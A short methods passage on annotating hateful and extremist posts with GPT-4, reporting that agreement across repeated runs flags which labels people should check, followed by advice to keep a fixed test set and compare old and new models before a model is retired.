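Repeated runs can help decide which posts a person should check. Pangakis and Wolken labelled each text at least five times with GPT-4 at temperature 0.7. GPT-4 gave the same label every time for about 85% of texts, and its accuracy on those was 19% higher than on the rest. Repeated runs may help less with subtle hate, given Zhang and colleagues' results on extremist tweets.

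After validation, the team should keep a few hundred of the labelled posts as a fixed test set and rerun the test whenever the model changes. When a developer announces a shutdown, the team should have the old and new models label the same posts while both are available. Users of text-davinci-003 had about six months to do this.
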